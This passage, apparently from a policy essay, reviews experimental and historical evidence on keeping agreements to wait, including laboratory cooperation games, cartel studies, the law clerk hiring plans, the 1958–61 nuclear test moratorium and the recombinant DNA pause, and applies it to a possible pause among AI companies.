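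In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) let players veto pledges. Students at the University of Auckland played in pairs, changing partners each round, and had 12 units each. Every unit a student contributed was worth 0.75 units to both. In the version without a veto, students contributed 2.6 units on average, with no pledges beforehand. In the version with a veto, they first made pledges, which took effect only if both students then approved. Otherwise each kept the original 12 units. Contributions in this version averaged 5.5 units, even with the 30 per cent of deals that a student rejected counted as zero. They held up over twenty rounds, while contributions without a veto fell.

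The partner who pledges more loses less if the deal is vetoed. If one student pledges all 12 units and the other only 6, a veto loses the first student 1.5 units and the second 7.5. A student can therefore offer a lot without risking much. The pledges are conditional, but they become binding once both students approve the deal, because the experimenter carries it out. Two companies would need a contract or an outside body to enforce their deal.

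The veto had less effect when students could profit from a failed deal. In another version, each student learned only after pledging whether they would get 6 or 18 units if the deal failed. Students approved just 46 per cent of these deals, and contributions averaged 3.3, not clearly different from 2.6. A company that thinks it might win an unrestricted race is in a similar position to a student who would get 18 units. Lippert and Tremewan tested only pairs, and a group of six has four more members who can reject a deal.

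### Keeping an agreement round after round

Earlier calculations showed how patient two firms must be to keep an agreement in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, checked this kind of condition against 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. In most of these experiments, subjects played several games, each of which continued after every round with a fixed probability that serves as the discount factor *d*.

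In games where the theory allows cooperation, 51 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round of their first game and 49 per cent in the first round of their seventh. In games where it doesn't, the rate fell from 34 to 14 per cent. Cooperation is therefore more common where the theory allows it, but still far from assured. Two experiments in which the theory allowed cooperation had the same 87.5 per cent chance of another round, yet 86 per cent of experienced subjects cooperated in one and at most 35 per cent in the other.

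The difference lies largely in what a player loses by cooperating when the other does not. The basic condition leaves out this loss because it takes for granted that the other player will cooperate until betrayed. Dal Bó and Fréchette also test a stricter condition, called risk dominance, under which a player would cooperate even if the other were equally likely to cooperate until betrayed or to break the agreement from the start. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, this raises the minimum *d* from 0.50 to 0.60. In experiments that met the stricter condition, 56 per cent of subjects cooperated in their seventh game, compared with 16 per cent in those that did not.

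Even 56 per cent is not a high rate. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high rates only where cooperation is worthwhile even for players who seriously doubt that the other will cooperate. At a *d* of 0.60, a player needs to see at least a 50 per cent chance that the other will cooperate. The required chance falls to 20 per cent at 0.75 and about 6 per cent at 0.90. Companies that want a pause to hold should therefore aim well above the theoretical minimum, for example by speeding up inspection or by limiting what a company loses if it alone keeps its word.

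Subjects also need practice before they respond strongly to the chance of future dealings. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent increases cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in a subject's first game. By the fifteenth game, the same change increases cooperation from 20 to 81 per cent. AI companies negotiating their first joint pause have had no such practice, so they may cooperate more or less than the theory predicts.

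### How fast the other side can react

Students do not reason far enough back from a known last day to abandon cooperation at the start, although backward induction implies that they should. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) reviews earlier experiments with ten-round games, in which most experienced subjects cooperated at first, began to break off around the fifth round, and rarely cooperated after the eighth.

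Friedman and Oprea kept the fixed end but varied how quickly players could respond. Pairs of students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma, then changed partners and played again, more than 30 times. Some could switch between cooperating and breaking at any moment and saw the other's choice at once. Others could switch only between eight equal periods, and a third group made one choice for the whole minute. Mutual cooperation paid 10. The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation.

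| Lone breaker gets | Both get if both break | Instant reactions | Eight steps | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All payoffs | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

With instant reactions, the typical student answered a breach within about 0.6 seconds, or 1 per cent of the game. Suppose A cooperates to the end unless B breaks first, and let *x* be the lone breaker's payoff and *y* the payoff when both break. Compared with guessing B's plan perfectly, A loses at most (*x* + *y* − 10) times the reaction time as a share of the game. With the hardest payoffs, that is 0.16 out of a possible 10 points, compared with 2 points in a game of eight steps. A player can lose far more by breaking off much too early, so one who can react quickly has good reason to wait.

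In further sessions with between two and 60 steps, cooperation rose steadily as the steps got shorter, and with one-second steps it came close to the level reached when players could react instantly. When somebody stopped cooperating before the last ten seconds, the pair eventually went back to cooperating in 85 per cent of cases. Most pairs that stopped for good did so with less than three seconds left.

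The relevant measure is reaction time as a share of the agreement's length. One per cent of a twelve-month pause is less than four days, and an eighth is about six and a half weeks. If inspectors visited every other month, the companies would react more slowly than players in the eight-step version, where half the payoffs produced no cooperation. Shortening the pause does not help, because the same delay would then be a larger share of it.

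### Early offers and AI races

There is less laboratory evidence on pre-emption. Niederle and Roth's hiring experiment agrees with their comparison of real markets, but it is about job offers, not product launches.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had players compete in a simulated AI race and found that falling behind led them to develop AI less safely. This agrees with the theory that competitors who are behind take more risks. The result is modest evidence about real AI companies, because the researchers chose how much the game rewarded recklessness.

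### From students to companies

The students in the climate games played for about €40 at most, and those in Santa Cruz took home an average of $17.50. Such small stakes may matter less than they seem to, because in theory only the ratios between payoffs count, and multiplying every payoff by a hundred million changes nothing. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no sign that the scale of the payoffs affected cooperation, although no laboratory can test stakes in the billions.

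Other differences are probably more important. Each student knew every payoff and saw what the others had done, while companies disagree about the size of the danger and can hide their work. The students also bore the whole loss when their group failed. A disaster caused by AI would fall mostly on people outside the companies, so a board may fear it less than a student fears losing €20. Companies also make decisions through directors, lawyers and investors, who may be more calculating than an undergraduate or slower to react.

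For these reasons, the comparisons between versions of a game are more useful than the rates. The students' 89 per cent rate is not a good reason to expect AI companies to keep a pause that often. It is more plausible that the companies would also cooperate more when they can respond quickly, and promise more than they deliver when nobody knows how much is needed.

Even the comparisons may fail if a company can win the race by breaking the agreement. In Friedman and Oprea's game, a student who broke the agreement gained for about half a second, until the other responded and they were even again. A company that trained in secret for two months might still be ahead after its rivals responded.

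## Statistical studies of cartels, industry codes and standards bodies

Economists have also studied hundreds of agreements between real competitors, who had far more at stake than the students. Most of these agreements were cartels, whose members fix prices, limit output or divide up markets. A cartel resembles an agreement to wait, because every member must hold back for as long as it lasts and can break it on any day. Industry safety codes and technical standards are closer to completion deadlines, since members promise to get something done.

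### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compared studies of cartels from the nineteenth century onwards. The average lifetime ranged from 3.7 years in one sample to 10 years in a sample of Japanese export cartels, which had government support. About half the cartels lasted less than five years, and between 12 and 37 per cent, depending on the sample, lasted ten or more. Producers of aluminium phosphide kept prices up only from January to November 1990, while the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

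Estimates of how long cartels last vary partly because researchers count differently. The 71 cartels in one sample from the 1920s and 1930s lasted 8.3 years on average, but the 28 that the Second World War did not cut short averaged only 3.7 years. Cartels also tend to collapse and form again. Copper producers had five between 1888 and the 1980s, lasting 2, 4, 6, 4 and 19 years. A researcher who treats a price war as a punishment within one long agreement will report a longer life than one who treats it as the agreement's end.

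*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examines 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, and fewer than one in ten ended within two years. Their durability doesn't show that a pause of a few months would be easy to keep, because cartel members make extra money every month they comply, while a company that pauses its research usually gives money up. The studies are more useful for showing what separates durable cartels from fragile ones.

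### The cartels that nobody caught

Some of these samples, including the 81 international cartels, come from prosecutors' files, which can bias estimates of how long cartels last in either direction. Suppose firms start equal numbers of cartels that would last one year and cartels that would last ten, and the authorities catch a tenth of all running cartels each year. They will catch 10 per cent of the one-year cartels and 65 per cent of the ten-year cartels, so ten-year cartels will make up 87 per cent of the files. But the authorities will have stopped those ten-year cartels after 4.6 years on average, so the files will also understate how long they could have lasted.

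Levenstein and Suslow think their figures are probably too high for cartel attempts as a whole, because very short cartels can vanish before anyone notices them. Stricter enforcement may add to this bias for a while if it makes the weakest cartels collapse at once and leaves the more durable ones for the authorities to find. A study by John Connor, Albert Metz and a co-author, whose abstract appears in Sokol's post *The Determinants of Cartel Duration*, found that cartels first detected by American or European agencies tended to last longer.

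Legal cartels provide a partial check on the figures for prosecuted ones, since their members had less to hide. American export cartels, which Congress exempted from antitrust law in 1918, had a median life of about 5.3 years. Cartels that US prosecutors pursued between 1955 and 1997 lasted an average of 5.4 years. The similarity is somewhat reassuring, although one figure is a median and the other an average, and the export cartels worked under different rules.

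### What ends a cartel

The first sections on game theory concentrated on secret cheating. In four samples of international cartels, between 24 and 59 per cent of cartels ended because of "cheating and disagreement". That category includes both secret undercutting, which breaks the agreement, and failure to settle next year's quotas, which can happen even when every member has kept it.

Levenstein and Suslow also reviewed case studies of fifty cartels in nineteen industries, in which researchers could often tell why a cartel ended. New competitors ended just over a third of the cartels, failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three. Members did cheat, but the others often tolerated it or settled the matter privately. American sugar refiners, for example, met weekly in the Sugar Institute, where an accused firm could defend itself. The refiners added rules as firms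 found new ways to cheat.

Antitrust authorities helped end about four-fifths of the 81 later cartels, but in 17 cases a member had gone to them to win amnesty. Such a confession is often a business decision. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, confessed to a cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive, but not to another in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel had lost most of its effect because Monsanto, a large producer, refused to join. The methylglucamine cartel had only two members, controlled the whole world market and was still profitable.

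Outsiders can undo a cartel quickly. Chinese producers increased their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and by 1994 the cartel's members had decided to give up. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would face the same problem if a developer outside it could use the time to catch up. Cheating may be a greater danger to such an agreement than to a cartel, because a vitamin maker that oversells one year can sell less the next, while an AI company cannot easily give back a technical lead.

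### What durable cartels have in common

Levenstein and Suslow estimated how various features changed a cartel's hazard, the risk that it ends in a given year if it has survived until then. They separated cartels that authorities broke up from those that collapsed from within, and counted amnesty applications as collapses from within. In the table, 0.5 means half the risk and 2 means double.

| Feature | Risk of collapse from within | Risk of being broken up by authorities |
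|---|---|---|
| Plan to compensate members who sell too little | 0.14 | Not estimated |
| Active help from a trade association | 0.22 | 2.52 |
| Retaliation against a member for cheating | 4.11 | 0.39 |
| Territories or customers assigned to each member | No clear effect | 0.23 |
| A member whose income does not cover its interest payments | 3.41 | Not estimated |
| More members | No clear effect | No clear effect |

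The compensation plans dealt with honest errors as well as cheating. In the vitamin A cartel, a company selling more than its quota had to slow down. If it was still well over at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the others to make up their shortfall. AI companies with a shared limit on computing power could use a similar rule, under which a company that exceeded the limit in one quarter would accept a lower one in the next. Nobody would have to prove bad faith or declare the agreement broken.

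The estimates are rough because only about thirty cartels collapsed from within. The 0.14 estimate for compensation is statistically compatible with values from about 0.03 to 0.6. Levenstein and Suslow also had to record a feature as present if the cartel had it at any time in its life. A cartel that lasts fifteen years has more chances to set up a compensation plan than one that lasts two, so the estimate probably exaggerates the plan's benefit. The same bias would make retaliation look safer than it is, yet retaliation was still associated with four times the risk.

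Zhou studied 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980, to see whether those that exchanged sales information and made transfers based on it lasted longer. In a simple comparison, they did not. Zhou suspected that cartels did not adopt this practice at random, perhaps because those in difficulty needed it most, and used language differences between member firms to correct for this. The corrected results were consistent with the practice lengthening a cartel's life. But the correction works only if language differences affect a cartel's life solely by making the practice harder to use. That is doubtful, since managers who share no language may also find it harder to trust each other.

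The finding about interest payments fits the theory of repeated games, in which an impatient firm is more likely to cheat. Financial trouble at a particular member mattered, while general interest rates made no clear difference. In an AI pause, the other signatories would have reason to worry about one that might run out of cash before the pause ended.

### A safety code with no penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association began its Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to the public's poor opinion of the industry, as Lenox (2004) recounts in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Members committed to codes of environmental, health and safety practice. Nash observes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes in industries that people distrust or regard as inherently unsafe. An accident at one company can damage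 every company's reputation, so each has a stake in how the others behave.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the plants of companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox measured the emissions that plants must report to the US government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

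The companies that joined still improved, though more slowly. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). The comparison doesn't prove that joining slowed anyone down, since the companies that joined may have had plants that were harder to clean up. But it is strong evidence against the idea that a public promise was enough to put members ahead.

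In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four such programmes run by American trade associations to see which firms join. Programmes with no explicit penalties tended to attract the more polluting firms in their industries, but Lenox and Nash did not find this where the association could expel members. Polluting firms gain the most from the respectability of membership, and without inspections or expulsions they can join without changing much. Four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations, but the pattern is a reason not to judge a code by how many companies sign it.

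A defender of the programme told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that a new management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme verified by outsiders. The data cover 1987 to 1996, so they cannot show whether these changes worked.

### Committees and modems

Cheating is rarely a problem for standards bodies, but long delays can be. In 2012 Timothy Simcoe published a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write many of the technical standards computers use to exchange data online. The task force took longer and longer to agree on standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial.

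More complicated technology could also have caused the delay, so Simcoe compared the task force's standards with its purely informational documents, which go through much of the same process but leave companies with less to fight over. He found that commercial participation was associated with longer delays for standards, but not in the same way for the other documents. He concluded that conflict over who would gain from a standard explained much of the slowdown. This agrees with the war of attrition described earlier, in which delay grows with the difference between winning and losing. AI companies would therefore probably agree on a common audit sooner if they drafted it before any of them had a product that depended on the details.

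Angelique Augereau, Shane Greenstein and Marc Rysman (2006) studied a case in which firms did not agree until an outside body stepped in. In 1997 manufacturers offered two incompatible kinds of 56K modem, which gave people faster internet access over a telephone line. A customer got the full speed only if their internet provider had the same kind of equipment. Most people in the industry expected providers to settle on one or the other.

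The three economists compared local markets and found that a provider was less likely to adopt a technology the more of its local competitors had chosen it. Providers seem to have wanted to differ from their rivals, perhaps because customers who own the wrong modem for a rival's service are less likely to switch. If they had wanted to match but failed to coordinate, most providers in many towns would probably have chosen the same technology. The split ended after the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, approved a single standard in 1998. Rivals who all say they want a common standard may therefore not be playing an assurance game. For instance, AI companies could each prefer a different safety test so that customers cannot easily compare their results.

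### Where the findings conflict

The cartel studies do not show that small agreements last longer, although the theory of stable groups suggests they should. In an American sample, 52 per cent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of larger ones. The sample had only 79 small cartels and 28 large ones, so chance could easily explain the difference. A more likely reason that small cartels did not last longer is that large ones nearly always relied on a trade association to pass on information and settle disputes. Six AI companies are few enough to manage without one, but the cartel results suggest that they would still do better with a permanent secretariat.

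Studies disagree even more about the effect of changing demand. Unpredictable demand shortened the lives of cartels between the world wars more than industry structure did. American export cartels tended to end in downturns their members could foresee, while German cartels before 1914 survived recessions and came under strain when business improved. Levenstein and Suslow found no clear effect of changing demand among their 81 cartels, none of which faced anything like the Great Depression. Several studies link fast growth to shorter-lived or fewer cartels, probably because growth attracts new firms and makes the future harder to predict. This is discouraging for AI companies, whose market is growing very quickly.

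Cartels tended to last longer in industries that had formed one before. Swedish brewers, for example, negotiated for a decade with little success, formed a cartel with better controls in 1894, and in 1906 began one that lasted fifty years. But a cartel may not become more stable as it ages. An American export cartel in its tenth year was between 28 and 48 per cent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth, perhaps because outsiders had had time to enter the market. AI companies might therefore gain more from a series of short pauses, with better terms each time, than from a single long one.

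Retaliation was associated with the collapse of cartels, while the lack of sanctions seems to have weakened Responsible Care. These findings are compatible, because a cartel whose threat of retaliation works doesn't need to carry it out, and so appears in the data as one that never punished anyone. Almost all the cartels had some threat of retaliation, but only 19 per cent ever carried it out, often when members were already fighting over the terms. The chemical companies faced no such threat in the years that King and Lenox studied.

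## Case histories of agreements to wait

Hospitals, judges, governments and scientists have all agreed to wait until a shared date. Some of these agreements failed within a year or two, and others held until the parties no longer needed them. In most cases we can trace who moved first, what excuse they gave and how the others responded.

### Medical interns

In the 1920s American hospitals tried to hire interns, doctors in their first year out of medical school, before other hospitals did. Three national associations passed resolutions in favour of waiting until late in the students' fourth and final year. The dean of Columbia University's medical school wrote in 1927 that the difficulty was persuading someone to take the lead. He announced that Presbyterian Hospital in New York would make no appointments until April, and hoped other hospitals would do the same. According to Roth's *The Origins,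 History, and Design of the Resident Match* (2003), they did not. By 1945 many hospitals were choosing interns at the start of the third year, and second-year students had begun to ask about internships.

The medical schools then got most hospitals to wait by agreeing, under the Cooperative Plan of 1945, to release no information about their students before a set date. Hospitals could not easily judge students without it. Over the following years the schools moved the date later, until hospitals were again hiring students in their final year.

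But now every hospital made its offers at the same time. In 1945 students had ten days to answer, and many waited until the last moment. Hospitals that were refused so late often lost their next candidates too, so they pressed for shorter deadlines each year, and by 1949 they rejected even 12 hours as too long. Some sent an offer by telegram and then telephoned to demand an immediate answer.

Hospitals also accused each other of contacting students early. But *The Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks* (Avery, Jolls and colleagues, 2001) finds no sign that cheating was a serious problem in these years. It attributes the plan's failure to the rush on the day the wait ended.

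After a trial run, the hospitals and schools adopted a central match for internships beginning in 1952. Students and hospitals still interviewed as before, but a central office then used their ranked lists to work out all the offers and refusals together. A hospital could ask for its favourite student without losing time if he preferred to go elsewhere, so it no longer had a reason to rush students.

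The match might still have failed without a late change to its rules. Suppose City and County hospitals have one place each. City ranks Ben first and Ann second, and County ranks Ann first and Carl second. Ann and Ben both prefer City, while Carl prefers County. Under the original proposal, the office would first pair hospitals and students who had ranked each other first, so Ben would go to City. It would then pair students with hospitals they had ranked first and that had ranked them second, so Carl would go to County. Ann would have no place, although County had ranked her first and she would gladly have gone there. She could have avoided this by pretending to prefer County, or by making a private deal with it before the match.

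Students led by W. Hardy Hendren of Harvard objected and won a different procedure. It works as if each hospital made offers down its list while each student kept the best offer so far. County makes its first offer to Ann, who keeps it because City never makes her one. The result is stable, meaning that no hospital and student can both gain from a private deal. British health regions later provided a rough test of how much stability matters. Several regions set up matches in the 1960s with rules like those of the original American proposal, and all of these collapsed as hospitals and students learned to bypass them. The regional matches that produced stable results survived.

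Students' distrust of hospitals also helped the American match. Avery and colleagues cite surveys in which 10 to 15 per cent of medical students said hospitals had pressed them for a commitment before the match. In another survey, a third of students thought hospitals had lied to them. A student who doubts that a hospital will keep its word has little reason to keep a promise to it, so these early deals did little damage to the match.

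From the 1970s to 1998, American employers of clinical psychology interns made all their offers by telephone on a single Selection Day, and applicants could hold them until four in the afternoon. Between 10 and 25 per cent of applicants reported that employers had broken the rules by contacting them earlier. Employers wanted to know who would accept, since a refusal late in the day could leave them with nobody. They could trust applicants' answers because the profession was small. "You see these people again," one programme director told the economist Alvin Roth. Repeated dealings, which are supposed to help competitors keep an agreement, also helped employers and applicants break this one together. Even so, the single date lasted about 25 years, until the profession adopted a centralised matching system.

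Some scholars dispute that early hiring was a market failure. Eric Posner's *Matching Markets and Labor Monopsony* revives George Priest's argument that hospitals made early offers because they could hold wages down and had to compete in some other way. On this view, the match strengthened the hospitals' power over pay. Roth replied that early hiring can have other causes and is not necessarily efficient. Even if Priest is right, the match stopped the rush, but his argument implies that a successful agreement among employers may come at the expense of the people they hire.

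### Law clerks before 2003

Federal judges in the United States hire recent law graduates as clerks, usually for a year or two. A judge hired Patricia Wald, who later became a judge herself, in May 1951, during her third and last year of law school. By the late 1990s many judges were hiring in the autumn or winter of the second year, when they had only first-year grades to go on. Avery and colleagues compared first-year grades with later ones for a class of about 550 at Harvard. Only 15 of the top 25 students after the first year were still in the top 25 at graduation. A student who finished fourth had ranked so low after the first year that the best-known judges would probably not have hired them.

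Judges tried repeatedly to set a date, and the average attempt lasted about three years. Avery, Jolls and colleagues (2007), in *The New Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks*, describe five of them:

| Year | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Applications from 15 September of the third year | Judges reported "rampant" defections and soon dropped it |
| 1986 | Applications from 1 April of the second year | Many judges ignored it |
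| 1989 | Interviews from 1 March | Too many judges said in advance that they would not comply |
| 1990 | Offers from noon on 1 May | Most appeals judges agreed, but some had "fast watches" |
| 1993 | Interviews from 1 March | More judges moved early each year, and the judiciary's governing body gave up in 1998 |

The 1990 date led to the same rush the hospitals had experienced. In the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hiring was practically over by 12:15. One judge got his first choice, but while he gave another applicant half an hour to think, his next eight or nine choices were taken.

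When Avery and colleagues surveyed appeals judges in 1999, 93 per cent said they would respect a date for hiring clerks in the third year of law school if virtually all their colleagues did, but 72 per cent did not believe that virtually all of them would. This is an assurance game in which the players have lost confidence in each other. The judges may also have overstated their willingness to comply, since their survey answers did not bind them.

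A few judges did not want an agreement. One told the researchers that cartels do not work because people cheat, including judges and law schools. Another, in a country town, explained that few top students would come there if they could wait for offers from the big cities, but that some would accept an early offer for certainty. Alex Kozinski, a well-known appeals judge, openly defended early offers as a bargaining tool. Such judges lose when everyone waits, and the others had no way to compensate them, as a cartel can by giving a dissatisfied member a larger quota.

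Cheating was also easy to hide. One judge asked an applicant to come in through the service entrance on a Saturday. In 1993 the judges had tried to copy the medical schools by asking law schools to hold back letters of recommendation until February. But professors could still telephone judges, and those who refused put their own students at a disadvantage. Only a few dozen applicants attracted serious competition, so a small number of calls was enough to defeat the rule.

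### The 2003 plan and its collapse

In March 2002 a group of appeals judges, brought together by Edward Becker and Harry Edwards, asked their colleagues to hire no clerks that year. Hiring would resume in the autumn of 2003 with third-year law students. Judges would otherwise have hired these same students in 2002, so a judge who skipped the year could still hire them. The plan moved hiring later without asking any judge to go without clerks.

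In surveys by Avery and colleagues in 2004 and 2005, about 85 per cent of judges preferred the new plan to the old free-for-all. Yet a third of those who replied in 2004 admitted starting interviews before the permitted date, and just under a quarter had made early offers. One applicant reported being scolded by a judge's clerk for "overly stringent adherence" to the timetable. Another received three voicemails during a 35-minute flight, in which a judge made an offer, urged a quick reply and then withdrew the offer.

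In 2004, 44 per cent of the judges surveyed thought that a substantial number or most of their colleagues had broken the date for interviews and offers, and in 2005 the figure was 58 per cent. Different judges may have replied in the two years, so cheating did not necessarily increase. Avery and colleagues warned that other markets with this much cheating had gone back to early hiring or adopted a match, though they thought the judges might settle into stable partial compliance.

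The federal law clerk hiring plan lasted ten years. Tobias reports in *Salvaging the 2013 Federal Law Clerk Hiring Season* that trial judges mostly followed it, while appeals judges did so less and less. A few judges refused to take part from the beginning, according to *Five Years After the Death of the Clerkship Plan*, a post on the legal blog Notice & Comment. Others joined but lost patience as more of their colleagues hired early.

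By 2012 law schools were helping students apply before the hiring plan's date. Georgetown said that it still followed the plan for judges who did, but had decided to accommodate judges who hired early because other law schools were doing so, according to Above the Law's *The Law Clerk Hiring Plan, R.I.P* (2012). Those schools could in turn justify this by pointing to the judges.

On 29 January 2013 the D.C. Circuit announced that its judges would each hire whenever they chose. They said they would all have preferred to keep the plan, but a growing number of judges elsewhere were hiring early, and continuing was no longer fair to students or judges. They also promised not to make offers that expired at once. The court left openly and gave its reasons, so this was an exit rather than a defection, but it gave the others no time to adjust. Its departure mattered more than most courts' would have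 because some of the strongest students had been willing to wait for a chance to work there. Judges elsewhere had waited in the hope of hiring students the D.C. Circuit turned down, and other judges had waited for those judges.

The trial court in Washington finished hiring by March, and several others did so by May. The original schedule for 2013 set applications for 19 August, calls to arrange interviews for 3 September, and interviews and offers for 9 September, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *OSCAR Notice*. In April the plan's organisers responded to the early hiring by allowing all of these to begin on 28 June, according to NALP (2013), an association of legal recruiters and law-school careers offices. The new schedule gave judges who had kept to the plan an earlier start, but it also put the whole competition for clerks into one day. By January 2014 the organisers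 had given up setting dates, according to NALP's *Judicial Clerkship Info for Career Services*.

Some judges were still waiting in 2013. Tobias found them in rural districts, but also in Chicago and Detroit. He suggests that some valued the plan, others knew there were plenty of good applicants, and others acted from loyalty or habit. A judge who doesn't expect to lose much by waiting can keep to a date whatever the others do.

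### The plan begun in 2018

In 2018 the D.C. Circuit and several other appeals courts restarted a shared timetable for hiring law clerks. Judges would not consider students until the summer after their second year, and would leave offers open for at least 48 hours. *Why I Fear the D.C. Circuit's Approach to Clerkship Hiring is Misguided* (2018), a post on the blog Notice & Comment, predicted trouble. Some judges had said plainly they would not take part, and one, on a visit to Boston, had told students to apply early to judges in her circuit. Judges in the middle of the country suspected, probably correctly, that the plan favoured the coasts, where an applicant can see many judges in one trip. Others thought one year of grades was enough. The post argued that a broken plan is worse than none, because students with good contacts learn which judges are hiring early, while the rest obey the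 rules and miss out.

The first signs of evasion came in early 2019, when 38 student groups at Harvard Law School urged students and professors to respect "the spirit" of the plan. Their letter suggested that some professors were already recommending students ahead of time (Zhang and Brown, *38 Harvard Law School Student Groups Sign Letter Supporting Clerkship Hiring Program*). By 2020 judges in six appeals courts had agreed to honour the plan, but Tobias (2020) expected some judges in those courts to ignore it. The organisers nevertheless extended it to June 2022, after favourable reviews from judges and law-school deans (Tipping the Scales, *Law Clerk Hiring Plan Gets Extension*), and it was still running in 2026.

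By then the judges had divided along political lines. *Unraveling in law clerk recruitment, along political lines* (2026) quotes the Harvard Crimson's finding that a growing number of judges, disproportionately conservative, were hiring Harvard students in their first year through informal networks. Most judges who hired at Harvard still followed the plan. Some students defended the early hiring on the grounds that there are too few conservative students, a defense that TaxProf Blog's *Judges Jump the Gun Again* (2026) calls absurd. Scarcity could still help explain the early hiring, since judges who all want the same few students have more reason to hurry. If conservative judges and students deal mainly with each other, the judges who wait also have little influence over those who don't.

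The plan has therefore continued despite several predictions that it would end, but only some judges follow it. The legal journalist David Lat describes those who still do as mostly liberals or Democratic appointees. He also reports that the organisers adjusted the 2026 timetable after complaints that fitting applications, calls and interviews into about a day had caused a mad scramble.

### Nuclear tests

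The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had only three parties, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and they never signed a common text. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped. The pause would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. He was willing to renew it each year if the talks made progress and the two sides set up a working inspection system. Britain made a similar offer.

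The Soviet Union exploded two devices, on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened. Eisenhower said on 7 November that this released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would continue to hold off for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing as well. If Eisenhower had treated the first breach as final, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

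In August 1959 the United States extended its pause in nuclear testing to the end of the year, and the Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers did so first. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the American pause would expire two days later, after which the United States would consider itself free to resume testing but would give notice before it did. From then on, neither government's promise was tied to a date.

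France had taken no part in the test-ban talks and had not promised to stop testing. It tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. Soviet negotiators complained that France could pass on what it learned to its allies while the Soviet Union refrained from testing, and warned that further French tests might force their country to resume testing.

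In July 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for new tests. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, passed him a note arguing against it, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The government announced its decision to resume testing on 30 August. It blamed Western threats during the Berlin crisis and French nuclear tests. It exploded the first bomb on 1 September and carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest bomb ever detonated, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September and atmospheric testing the following April.

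Whether the Soviet Union broke its word depends on how one reads its 1959 promise. France, a Western power, had tested 18 months before, so the condition had arguably already failed. But the Soviet Union kept negotiating while it secretly prepared a long series of tests, and it gave two days' warning. Kennedy, who had succeeded Eisenhower, concluded in March 1962 that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. Other countries could detect a large explosion from thousands of kilometres away but could not see the preparations that gave the Soviet Union its head start.

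The Americans had also used a loose definition of a weapons test. In 1960 and 1961, scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran warhead safety experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower had approved them on the grounds that they were not weapons tests. The experiments were tiny compared with the later Soviet tests, but an inspector might have found it hard to accept that they didn't count.

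Even so, the three countries went without a test explosion for 34 months, 20 of them after Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume. Probably neither side wanted the world to blame it for starting again. In 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they were easiest to detect, but still allowed them underground.

### Battleships

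The Washington naval treaty of February 1922 stopped the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy from starting new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the ban for the three largest navies to the end of 1936. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so rivals would have had time to respond to a violation. The navies competed instead in cruisers, whose numbers the 1922 treaty did not limit. Japan had accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, but came to resent this and demanded equality. On 29 December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the treaty expired on 31 December 1936. The notice period kept shipyards from starting new ships early, but navies could still plan them. Britain laid down two battleships the day after the treaty expired, and Japan began building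 the Yamato in November 1937, having started design work in 1934.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried mainly about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about inserting genes from animal viruses. The pause was to last until scientists had assessed the dangers or found ways to contain them. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met to do this at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with precautions that grew stricter with the risk, and advised against the most dangerous experiments altogether. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

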